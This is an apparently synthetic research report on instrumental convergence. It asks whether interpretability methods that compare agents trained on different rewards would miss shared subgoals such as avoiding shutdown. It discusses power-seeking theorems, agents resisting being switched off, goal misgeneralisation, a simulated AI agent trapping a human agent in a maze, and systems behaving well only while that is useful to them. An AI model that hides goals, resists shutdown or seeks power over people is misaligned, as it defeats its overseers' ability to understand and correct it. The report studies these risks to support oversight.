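# Instrumentally convergent subgoals in the representations shared by agents trained on different rewards

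## Comparing agents to find their goals, and the objection from common subgoals

One proposed way to find out what goal an AI agent has acquired in training is to train several agents in the same environment, each on a different reward, and compare their internals. Researchers set aside whatever the agents share as knowledge of the environment and interpret the differences as the agents' goals. One objection is that many different rewards call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation, getting around and gathering resources. If the agents represent those steps in the same way, researchers will discard them along with the knowledge of the environment.

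### Rewards, policies and values

An agent here is a program that observes the state of an environment, chooses an action and observes the next state. At each step it receives a reward, a number that the designer's formula assigns to what just happened. Training adjusts the agent to accumulate more reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

Reward that comes later usually counts for less. Each further step into the future multiplies its weight by a discount rate, written $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1. Training therefore aims at the sum

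$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

and the optimal value of a state is the largest such sum that an agent can expect from there. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, give a simple case. In a maze without chance events, where the only reward is for reaching a target, the optimal value of a square is $\gamma^d$, with $d$ the number of steps to the target along the shortest path. At a discount rate of 0.9, a square ten steps away is worth about 0.35. At 0.5 it is worth about 0.001, and the target has almost no influence until the agent is close to it. In practice designers often choose a rate close to 1, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). That choice matters for everything below, because preparation costs something now and pays off later, and a short-sighted agent has little reason to prepare.

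Two different rewards can also make the same behaviour optimal. For example, doubling every number in a reward doesn't change the best policy. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare such cases to two sentences with the same meaning. A useful comparison therefore needs rewards whose best policies differ in at least some states.

### World models, features and two sorts of goal

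To do well in a complicated environment, an agent needs information about how that environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and an action. That function doesn't include reward, so agents with quite different goals can use the same world model.

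In a neural network agent, such information must appear in the activations, the numbers that the network's units compute from the current input. A feature is a single unit, or a direction in activation space, that represents something identifiable, such as the position of a door. Letcher and colleagues contrast what an agent understands about the world with what it values. The comparison method is an attempt to separate the two inside the network, feature by feature.

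A terminal goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental subgoal is one it pursues because it helps achieve something else. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, built small grid worlds where this difference is easy to see. In one grid, a locked door blocks the way to the target square, so the agent has to fetch a key first. Another grid has the key but no door, so an agent that wanted the key only to open the door should no longer fetch it.

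A convergent subgoal serves many different terminal goals, whereas the key serves one purpose in one kind of grid. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate aims improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His everyday example is filing a tax return. People with very different goals can all avoid trouble by filing on time.

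Suppose someone tried to learn what these three people live for by listing everything in their heads and crossing out whatever appears on all three lists. That would remove their city's street plan, the multiplication table, and filing a tax return, even though the last is something they do and not just something they know.

### Why researchers look inside the network

Designers choose the reward, but they do not directly choose what the network learns from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent's learned goal differed from the rewarded one, and its performance in training had not revealed the difference.

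Changing the level revealed the coin agent's goal, but Arghal and colleagues give two reasons why behaviour may be a poor guide in general. An agent that keeps failing at a task may have the goal but lack the ability. And a system with a goal its designers did not intend may behave well for as long as good behaviour is useful to it. Richens and colleagues also point out that methods for inferring a goal from a policy need a world model as well. An agent that takes a detour could want something on the longer path, or it could wrongly believe that the shorter one is blocked.

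Some researchers look for the goal directly. *High-level interpretability*, a research agenda, defines an internal objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to pick actions leading to its target outcome. This gives investigators a rough idea of what to look for, but by the agenda's own account, the properties it lists so far cannot distinguish an objective from other things that action selection uses, including information from the world model. For example, if an agent runs through a maze to a piece of cheese, its network has to represent where the cheese is and where the walls are. The agent uses both to choose its actions, and an investigator with only this one agent has no obvious way to tell which belongs to the goal.

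Comparing the first agent with a second one helps identify the first agent's goal. Suppose the second agent runs through the same mazes but is rewarded for reaching a corner. It needs information about the walls as much as the first agent does, but the cheese doesn't affect its reward. If both networks represent the walls, and only the first still represents the cheese in the layers close to the choice of action, then the cheese is probably part of the first agent's goal.

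Comparing agents trained on different rewards works like a controlled experiment. The environment stays fixed and the reward varies, so any consistent difference between the agents should come from the reward. The investigator runs all the agents on the same inputs, records their activations, identifies and removes the shared component, and tries to interpret the component specific to each agent. The agents can learn from scratch, or they can be copies of one trained agent, trained further on different rewards.

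If a feature differs between agents trained on different rewards, we can fairly safely infer that it depends on the reward, provided that chance differences between training runs average out. The inference that a feature is knowledge rather than a goal because it appears under every reward in the comparison is much weaker, since the feature may represent a subgoal that all of those rewards made worth pursuing.

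### Three operations called subtraction

How much of a common subgoal disappears depends on what "subtracting what is shared" means, and researchers use the phrase for quite different operations. An invented example with two warehouse robots illustrates the difference. Robot A earns reward for fetching red parcels and robot B for fetching blue ones, and both have to keep their batteries charged. Two numbers describe each network's activations on some input. The first is the activity along a direction that represents "go and recharge", and the second is the activity along a direction where positive means red and negative means blue. Robot A is at (5, 1) and robot B is at (3, −1).

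The simplest operation is to subtract the average. The mean of the two robots is (4, 0), which leaves (1, 1) for A and (−1, −1) for B. This removes the level of recharging they share but keeps the difference between them, so A still shows more recharging than B. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) does this within a single language model, taking the average activation for each of 171 emotions and subtracting the mean of those averages. When the quantity is optimal value and the average runs over many rewards, that average is, up to normalisation, what Alexander Turner and colleagues call POWER, a measure of how useful a state is to agents with many different goals.

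Projecting out a common subspace removes more. The investigator finds the directions that the agents share and deletes everything along them. If the columns of $Z$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the shared directions, a vector $w$ becomes $w - ZZ^{\top}w$. In the warehouse, the shared direction is recharging, and the robots end up at (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes both the common level and the difference between 5 and 3, so the investigator can no longer tell that A valued recharging more than the other robot did.

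The result depends on how the investigator picks the shared directions. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) analyzes how training on each task changes a model's weights. It counts a direction as shared if its eigenvalue, roughly a score for how well the tasks agree, exceeds a threshold. Because real tasks seldom line up perfectly, it sets the threshold looser than the theoretical value, so more directions count as shared. A variant in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) adds up the weight changes from all tasks and takes the strongest directions of the sum. The emotion study also has a projection step, but its directions come from emotionally neutral text. It runs the model on that text, finds the main directions of variation, and removes them from every emotion vector.

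The remaining operation sorts features into lists. An investigator trains a dictionary, a large set of features that can reconstruct a network's activations using only a few features at a time. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. The version in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the dictionary in advance into features exclusive to the first model, features exclusive to the second, and shared features. For the robots, "red parcel" would go on A's list and "blue parcel" on B's. "Recharge" would go on the shared list however strong it is in either robot, so someone who reads only the exclusive lists would miss it.

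The mean, the subspace and the shared list all remain available after these operations, so an investigator could search them for subgoals. But subgoals and world knowledge are still mixed together in them, which is the problem the comparison was supposed to solve.

### The objection in five premises

Laid out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. Many rewards induce the same subgoals.
2. Training stores these subgoals as features.
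3. The features are alike across agents.
4. The comparison therefore files them as shared.
5. They are the subgoals that matter most for safety.

Theorems and simulations can show how many rewards make a given subgoal worthwhile, but many need not mean all. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, sets aside "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off. An agent also may not pursue a subgoal that would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into a claim about which subgoals are useful and a claim about which ones agents will pursue. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he has other values that weigh against it. Results about ideal agents support the claim about usefulness, but testing the claim about pursuit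 requires studying trained agents.

A trained network could well have no feature for a subgoal, even when the agent's behaviour clearly serves that subgoal. An agent that plans may work out each time, from its map and its terminal goal, that it needs the key. An agent that runs on habits may end up at the charger without any part of it representing "recharge". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumption behind the whole search for goals, that they correspond to distinct internal states an investigator can measure. This doubt counts against the comparison method as much as against the objection to it.

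If the subgoal features do exist, finding out whether they are similar across networks requires comparing the networks, whether they are game agents or language models. Two robots might both seek the charger but represent that subgoal in unrelated directions. The subgoal would then appear in the component specific to each robot, and the investigator might mistake it for part of the terminal goal. That mistake is less worrying than missing the subgoal, because the investigator has at least detected it.

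The step that assigns a common subgoal to the shared part is partly arithmetic, as the warehouse example shows, and researchers can test it on agents built with an explicit shared part. It also depends on which agents are compared. If robot B ran on mains power, recharging would be specific to robot A and would remain after all three operations. So the inference in the fourth premise holds only when every agent compared has the subgoal.

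The evidence on safety consists of tests of whether current systems act to preserve themselves and arguments about what more capable systems would do. The best-known argument holds that agents with many different goals will seek power over people, to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of this argument fail to show that agents would pursue power to that degree. The objection from common subgoals needs only a weaker claim, because someone who wants to know whether an agent would resist being switched off has a reason to care about a hidden subgoal of self-preservation even if it would not lead to catastrophe.

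Losing the common subgoals might be harmless if an investigator who has the right terminal goal and a good world model can derive them by planning on the agent's behalf. This works if the investigator plans about as well as the agent and the subgoals have stayed instrumental, but neither condition is certain. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to collect keys for their own sake, ignoring the chests when keys were plentiful. Nobody could derive that preference from the goal of opening chests. If all the agents in a comparison had developed it, the investigator would have discarded it with everything else they shared.

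## What is removed when the average over rewards is subtracted

Subtracting the average over all the agents is the simplest kind of subtraction, and we can calculate exactly what it removes from optimal values. In practice, investigators subtract activations, so the result carries over only if networks store something like values in a suitable form. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

### The average is POWER in different units

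Suppose the agents' rewards come from some probability distribution, and write $V^*_R(s)$ for the optimal value of state $s$ under reward $R$. Averaging over the distribution gives one number, $\bar V(s)$, for each state. Every agent's optimal value is then this average plus a deviation:

$$V^*_R(s) = \bar V(s) + D_R(s)$$

Here $\bar V$ is the shared component and $D_R$ is the component specific to the agent with reward $R$. If all the agents value a state equally, $D_R$ is zero at that state for every agent, however much they value it.

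Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use the same average to measure power, which they understand as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent's optimal value under one reward measures how well it could achieve that one goal, so the average over rewards measures how well placed it is for goals in general. They make two corrections. The agent receives $R(s)$ for the state it starts in whatever it does next, so they subtract that. Optimal values also tend to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so they rescale:

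$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Rearranging the definition gives the average in terms of POWER:

$$\bar V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R(s)] + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}(s)$$

So the average is POWER times a constant, plus the mean reward of the state itself. If every state has the same mean reward, the average and POWER rank the states identically. Subtracting the average therefore subtracts POWER. Turner and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, since they use POWER to study what optimal agents tend to do and do not discuss comparing networks. This report applies their definition to the comparison method, and the three-agent example below and the inferences from it are also its own.

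We can check the algebra with one of their examples. The reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. At a dead end, the agent has to stay forever and expects 1/2 per step, so POWER is 1/2. At another state, it can either stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It takes the better of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average, so POWER is 2/3. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the constant is 9, and the formula gives average values of $0.5 + 9 \times 1/2 = 5$ for the dead end and $0.5 + 9 \times 2/3 = 6.5$ for the other state. Subtracting the average therefore removes 1.5 more at the second state than at the dead end, and this difference is the value of having a choice to the average agent.

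The average agent can differ from most agents. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the action leading to the higher-POWER state is optimal for only a third of rewards. That action gives access to one extra long-run outcome but is a detour to any of the others. Subtracting the average can therefore remove a preference that most of the compared agents don't have.

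Trained agents are also rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues extend POWER to such agents by replacing the best possible policy with the best one the agent has found. In their example, an agent can reach five final states, but two of them can be reached only through two particular actions among an astronomically large number. With uniform random rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the start. An agent that has learned to reach the three easy states has 3/4, and one that has learned to reach all five has 5/6. The average over real agents therefore includes only the opportunities those agents have learned to use.

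### Three agents and a dead end

The loss is most complete in the following example. From the start state, an agent moves to either a dead end or a hub. From the hub it can move to any of three end states, where it stays. Agent 1 earns 1 per step in end state 1 and nothing elsewhere, and agents 2 and 3 earn the same in end states 2 and 3, respectively. The discount rate is 0.9.

An agent in its own end state collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. The hub is one step earlier, so it is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and the start is worth 8.1.

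| State | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average | Deviation of agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Dead end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hub | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| End state 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | +6.67 |
| End state 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | −3.33 |
| End state 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 | −3.33 |

All three agents stand to lose everything by entering the dead end. Their values show this clearly, with 9 for the hub against 0 for the dead end. In the deviations both numbers are 0. The specific component of agent 1 shows that it wants end state 1, and nothing in it suggests that the agent would avoid the dead end. If the dead end represents being switched off, the investigator has correctly identified the agent's terminal goal and has no sign that the agent would resist. (A fourth agent that earned its reward in the dead end would change these numbers.)

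The deviations can also mislead. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved that anyone who knows how the environment works can recover an agent's reward at a state from its optimal values, by subtracting $\gamma$ times the value of the best next state from the value of that state. For agent 1 this gives the correct rewards, $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$ at end state 1 and $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$ at the hub. If the investigator applies the same method to the deviations, the result at the hub is $0 - 0.9 \times 6.67 = -6$. The investigator would conclude that agent 1 likes end state 1 but dislikes the hub so much that entering it is no better than entering the dead end.

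The 6 is the value of having options. Turner also proved that the average of the optimal values is never less than the optimal value of the average reward. In the example, the average reward is 1/3 per step in each end state, so an agent trained on it would value the hub at 3. The average of the three agents' values is 9, because each agent can choose the end state where its own reward is highest. The subtraction removes this difference of 6, and the faulty reconstruction turns it into a penalty.

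Planning a route from the start state to end state 1 would bring back the preference for the hub, but it needs a map of the environment.

### The map is in the average too

Agent 1's values fall by a factor of 0.9 with each step away from its end state: 10, 9, 8.1. The values therefore contain information about distances as well as preferences. Turner showed that in environments without chance events, we can reconstruct the whole layout from the optimal values for a set of rewards, if we know which values belong to which reward. One reward per state is enough, set to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. For each such reward, the other states with the highest value must be those that can reach the rewarded state in one step (if any can reach it at all), so repeating this for every state gives all the connections. The result fails when chance plays a part, because an action that is never the best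 choice does not affect the optimal values.

This theorem needs the separate values for each reward. The average alone contains less information, but it still depends on the layout. If someone blocks the passage from the hub to end state 3, agent 3 can no longer gain anything from the hub, and the hub's average value drops from 9 to 6. So the 9 reflects both the world, where three end states lie one step beyond the hub, and the agents, which all have reason to go to the hub. Adding more agents of the same kind gives 9 again. Comparing agents can't by itself separate the subgoal from the world model, because all the agents share both.

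Subtracting the average can also leave knowledge of the world in the deviations, which are supposed to contain the goal. Suppose the passage from the hub to end state 1 is one step longer than the others. Agent 1 now values the hub at 8.1, while the other two still value it at 9. The average is 8.7, so agent 1's deviation is −0.6. This deviation comes from the length of a passage, but it makes the hub look slightly worse to agent 1 than the dead end, which still has a deviation of 0.

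### From values to activations

For the calculation to apply exactly to a network, the activations of agent $i$ in state $s$ would need to have roughly this form:

$$h_i(s) = V_i(s)\,u + \text{everything else}$$

where $V_i(s)$ is the value and $u$ is a direction in activation space that is the same for all the agents. Averaging the activations would then average the values. This assumes that networks store values, that they store them linearly, and that different agents use the same direction.

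A network can choose the right actions without storing values. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The agent needs only two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The value of its situation depends on how many parts are still to come, which doesn't affect the decision. Many training methods use an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values to help train the actor. In theory, only the critic has to represent value.

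In practice, the actor may represent value as well. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on a benchmark of 16 video games, with the actor and critic either sharing one network or using separate ones. For PPO, a common method that adjusts the policy directly, the separate actor carried 23% more information about the agent's actions than the joint network did. It also carried 37% more information about value, although its training did not require this. They attribute this to the critic's influence on which situations the agent visited. The observations there contained more information about value, but the actor did not extract a noticeably larger fraction of it.

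The training method affects representations at least as much as the architecture does. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks, identical except for their output layers, to solve the same maze. One learned by DQN, which estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, and the other by PPO. Halvagal and colleagues then measured how similar each network's activations were for pairs of positions. The DQN network had similar activations for positions made equivalent by the maze's symmetry, which also have equal value. The PPO network had similar activations for positions with the same best action. A third method, which learns values but collects data the way PPO does, produced the DQN pattern, so the learning objective is the likely cause. The paper used only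 cosine similarity, and the pattern was weaker in Pong.

This weakens the claim that subtraction removes POWER from a network, but it doesn't weaken the objection from common subgoals. Suppose the three agents above store only their best action. At the start all of them store "go to the hub", and at the hub each stores a different action. Subtracting the average removes "go to the hub", just as it removed the 9.

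A formula in Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, leads to the same result for action probabilities. It holds for an idealised agent that also gets some credit for keeping its choices random:

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}$$

Here $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. The policy therefore determines the difference in value between two actions, but not the value of either. At the start, the gap between "hub" and "dead end" is the same for all three agents by symmetry, so subtracting the average log-probabilities removes it.

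Some networks do store value. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a PPO agent that plays Pong at expert level with only three active units in one layer. One of these units carries almost no information about which way to move, but its activity correlates with the value of the situation at 0.52. The paper's explanation is that the policy and the value estimate share the same features, so the three units have to serve both. Removing this unit cut the agent's best score from 19.4 to 7.4, so the policy must use it too, since only the policy output chooses actions. A small network given all three units could predict value almost perfectly, but no single unit accounted for more than 27% of the variation in value.

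Xu and colleagues looked for value in language models, defining it as the probability that the model will reach a correct answer. They trained a small network to predict this probability from the activations, then discarded most of the network's inputs and found that less than 1% of the hidden units were enough to predict it. Before the model begins to answer, the prediction is only moderately good, averaging 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

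*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, stresses that this kind of result shows only which information can be decoded from the activations, and that showing a causal role requires an intervention. Xu and colleagues intervened on a model that solved 75.2% of a set of mathematics problems. Switching off the top 1% of value units in a single layer reduced this to 20.3%, averaged over four layers, while switching off random units left it at 74.6%. They call the evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen units may overlap with those that have large activations. The experiment also gives little evidence about how a model represents subgoals, because the chance of a correct answer is the value of finishing the task.

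Even a network that stores value may not store it along a straight line. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes several features that do not behave like directions, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, and numbers, which others arrange in a spiral. Whether a feature appears linear can also depend on how it is defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear methods identified pieces as black or white with 62 to 75% accuracy, but as "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy.

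In the three-agent example, subtraction gives zero at the hub whatever code the networks use for the number 9, as long as they all use the same one. The code matters when the agents agree only partly. Suppose agent 1 earns 2 per step instead of 1, which doesn't change its behaviour. The hub is now worth 18 to agent 1 and 9 to the others, so the average is 12 and the deviations are +6, −3 and −3. But if the networks represent value with a unit that reaches its maximum activation at a value of 9, all three activations are identical and their deviations are zero.

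A comparison also involves only a handful of agents, while POWER is an average over a distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on that distribution, and that if the only reward in it is for being in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. Suppose 5% of all rewards make the dead end attractive. A random sample of three agents would have an 86% chance of including none of these rewards, and a sample of ten would have a 60% chance. The subgoal of avoiding the dead end would then look universal when it isn't. Subtracting the average of a small sample also removes part of each agent's terminal goal, because each agent contributes to the average. End state 1 is worth 10 to agent 1, but with three agents its deviation from the average is only 6.67. It would be 5 with two agents and 9.9 with a hundred, each with its own end state.

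The assumption that all the agents use the same direction is the one most likely to fail for networks trained separately. Suppose each of the three agents represents the value of the hub along its own direction, $u_1$, $u_2$ or $u_3$, and all three directions are perpendicular. This is a reasonable guess for unrelated codes, since Lee and colleagues report that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in spaces with many dimensions. Agent 1's activation is $9u_1$ and the average is $3u_1 + 3u_2 + 3u_3$, so subtracting the average leaves $6u_1 - 3u_2 - 3u_3$. The length of this remainder is about 7.3, roughly 80% of the original 9. The common subgoal therefore stays mostly in the specific components, as it did for the two robots that represent the charger in unrelated directions.

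Agents that start as copies of one model are more likely to share a code. Xu and colleagues compared two models that different developers had trained further from the same base, and found that their value units overlapped more than expected by chance. Both models had learned from rewards for answers that a program can check, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when the rewards differ. Investigators have good reason to prefer copies trained by the same method, because the two maze networks of Halvagal and colleagues differed strongly despite having the same reward. But the more alike the agents' codes are, the more completely subtracting the average removes the subgoals they share.

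## How many rewards lead to the same subgoals: theorems, simulations and objections

Comparing agents can only discard a subgoal as common if the agents share it. In the three-agent example they all did, because each earned its reward somewhere beyond the hub. How typical that is depends on how many rewards make the same intermediate step worthwhile. Theorems address this question for ideal agents.

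### Counting rewards by rearranging them

There are infinitely many possible rewards, so a claim about "most" of them needs a way to count them. Turner and colleagues take one reward, list every way of rearranging its values over the states of the environment, and count how many of these variants favour each action.

Their main example is a small environment with two rooms. At the start, an agent can go left, go right, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each room has an entrance and two further states, and an agent that has entered a room can't go back. In the right room, the agent can stay in either of the two states indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in only one of the two and has to step back out of the other.

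Thorstad gives a reward for this environment that makes shutdown the best choice: 3 for the shutdown state, 2 for each of the two states in the left room, 1 for each of the two in the right room, and 0 elsewhere. Rearranging the same numbers can change the best choice. A far-sighted agent goes right if we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, and left if we swap it with the 2 in the left-hand state where the agent can stay.

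The proof that at least as many variants favour right as left goes like this. Swap every state in the left room with its counterpart in the right room. Anything the agent could do on the left then corresponds to something it can do on the right, so the right-hand options contain a copy of the left-hand ones. Now take any reward $R$ that makes going left strictly better than going right, and apply the same swap to its values to get a new reward $R'$. Writing $V_R(\text{left})$ for the most an agent can earn under $R$ by going left, we have

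$$V_{R'}(\text{left}) \le V_R(\text{right}) < V_R(\text{left}) \le V_{R'}(\text{right})$$

The outer two inequalities hold because every plan on the left has a copy on the right that earns the same amount under the swapped reward, and the right may also offer a better one. The middle inequality is our starting assumption. So $R'$ favours going right. Because different rewards have different swapped versions, each variant that favours left has its own partner that favours right, and at least as many variants favour right as left. For some rewards, more variants favour right than left, because the right room has an extra option (staying in the second state) that can be the best of all.

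This argument works at every discount rate, but it needs an exact copy, and many environments don't contain one. The hub environment from the three-agent example doesn't, because an agent reaches the dead end in one step and the end states in two, so no relabelling turns one plan into the other. Turner and colleagues have another theorem for such cases, about agents that care only about their long-run average reward, which is the limit as the discount rate approaches 1. Arrival times don't matter to these agents, so it's enough for the long-run outcomes on one side to contain a copy of those on the other.

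The hub environment has four long-run outcomes: the dead end and the three end states. If their rewards all differ, the dead end has the highest reward in exactly a quarter of the rearrangements of those rewards, and the hub is the right choice in the other three quarters. With 99 end states, the hub would be the right choice in 99% of them.

For agents that discount the future, we can work out the share if the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent prefers the hub when

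$$r_{\text{dead}} < (1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{hub}} + \gamma \max(r_1, r_2, r_3)$$

The chance that a uniform random number falls below $x$ is $x$, so the share of rewards favouring the hub is the average of the right-hand side, $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma) + \tfrac{3}{4}\gamma = 0.5 + 0.25\gamma$. This share is 52.5% at a discount rate of 0.1 and 72.5% at 0.9.

Turner and colleagues apply the long-run theorem to being switched off. Designers often model shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, which makes it one long-run outcome among many. In a Pac-Man position where one move means immediate death, the other moves keep thousands of long-run outcomes within reach, so most rearranged rewards favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's actual score. The theorem concerns only where agents end up. A robot that could idle in the centre of a room will tend not to settle there,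 but it may cross the centre many times.

The theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that always observes which state it is in, and a policy that is optimal for its reward. An agent with an optimal policy behaves as if it understood its environment perfectly. Few trained networks satisfy all three conditions.

### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes the last two conditions. It considers decision-makers that range from optimal to random, including some that learn by interacting with an environment. Many are retargetable, which roughly means that changing a parameter, such as which outcome earns the reward, can redirect them from one outcome to another. The paper finds that retargetability is sufficient for a tendency to seek power.

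The hub environment shows why optimal choice matters so little. Suppose an agent goes to its favourite of the four long-run outcomes 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. Averaged over all rearrangements of its reward, it ends up in the dead end a quarter of the time. So does an agent that always picks the worst outcome. This happens because three of the outcomes are on one side and only the dead end is on the other.

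The agent does need to be able to reach the various outcomes when its reward favors them. If a network never discovers during training what lies beyond the hub, changing its reward won't make it go there, and the count is little help in predicting what it will do.

### Where POWER is high in a maze

Edouard Harris, with help from Simon Suo, computed POWER, the normalised average of optimal value over many rewards, for every position in several grid worlds. In each world, an agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell. Harris drew a random reward between 0 and 1 for each cell, calculated the optimal policy, repeated this many times, and averaged the results.

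One of the grids is a maze of 31 cells. At a discount rate of 0.01, POWER is highest at the junctions, lower in the corridors and lowest at the dead ends. An agent this short-sighted considers only its next step, so its POWER is close to the expected value of the best reward it can reach in one move. The expected maximum of $k$ random numbers between 0 and 1 is $k/(k+1)$. An agent at a dead end has two options (stay or go back), so its POWER is about 2/3. It has three options in a corridor, which gives about 3/4, and four at a junction of three corridors, which gives about 4/5.

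At a discount rate of 0.99, the high values concentrate in a few cells near the centre of the maze. One junction is at least ten steps from the far corner, while a more central one is within seven steps of every cell. The short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both, but the far-sighted agent has more at the central one.

But the differences on the far-sighted map are small. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. At a discount rate of 0.99 and with rewards between 0 and 1, the POWER of neighbouring cells can differ by at most 0.01. A patient agent in the wrong part of a maze can walk to the right part, but an agent that has been switched off can't walk back. We should therefore expect far-sighted agents with different rewards to agree strongly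 about avoiding irreversible losses and only weakly about where to stand.

Harris then put two agents in the maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent learned first, then Harris froze its policies and trained the AI agent against them. The two agents' rewards were unrelated, but positions with high POWER for one still tended to have low POWER for the other. In one version, the agents couldn't occupy the same cell, and the far-sighted AI agent had the most POWER where it was about to trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. When Harris varied the discount rate, this advantage appeared fairly abruptly above a certain value. Harris describes the findings as anecdotal, not systematic, but they suggest that whether blocking others is worthwhile for an agent could depend on its discount rate, even when the rewards are the same.

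### Curious agents that avoid dying

All of these results concern calculated policies. For trained networks, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) provides some of the best evidence. It reports on agents trained in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without any reward from the game. The agents were rewarded only for surprise, measured as the prediction error of a separate model that learned to predict the result of each action.

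Burda and colleagues took care not to reward survival by accident. Training programs usually signal the end of an episode, and the agent loses any reward it would have earned afterwards. If an agent earns positive reward at every step, this alone gives it a reason to keep the game going. The researchers therefore removed the signal, so that losing the last life was an ordinary transition back to the start of the game.

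The agents learned to avoid dying anyway. Dying returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that it held no surprises. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated during play, and losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. When curious agents played both sides in a version of Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that the game emulator malfunctioned.

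So surviving helped the agent earn a reward that has nothing to do with points. An agent trained on the Breakout score also has to keep the ball in play, so we would probably find this subgoal in both agents if we compared them.

The experiment is limited evidence for convergence. For most of the games, the researchers measured score rather than how long the agents survived. Curious agents outscored randomly acting ones in 70 to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the prediction model represented the screen, and did worse than random in a few. Burda and colleagues suspect that game designers tend to put new things where good play leads, which would make curiosity and score unusually similar rewards.

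The survival subgoal also depended on what happened after death. If dying had opened an unfamiliar level, the same curiosity would have given the agents a reason to die. Burda and colleagues also point out that an agent with negative rewards will try to end an episode as quickly as possible if that stops the penalties. If a comparison included such an agent, survival would no longer be a subgoal common to all the agents.

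### Does the counting say anything about what agents will do?

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines the convergence thesis with a different way of drawing goals at random. An agent's desires assign a number to each complete way the world could turn out, including the agent's own acts, and all worlds are equally desirable on average. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is staying alive or gathering resources.

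Gallow finds that agents with random desires are biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving their desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. The bias against chance can be modest. In one example with three acts, the probabilities of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias doesn't necessarily favour survival, since keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than destroying it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rational agents will preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal isn't thereby failing to take the means to a goal it still has.

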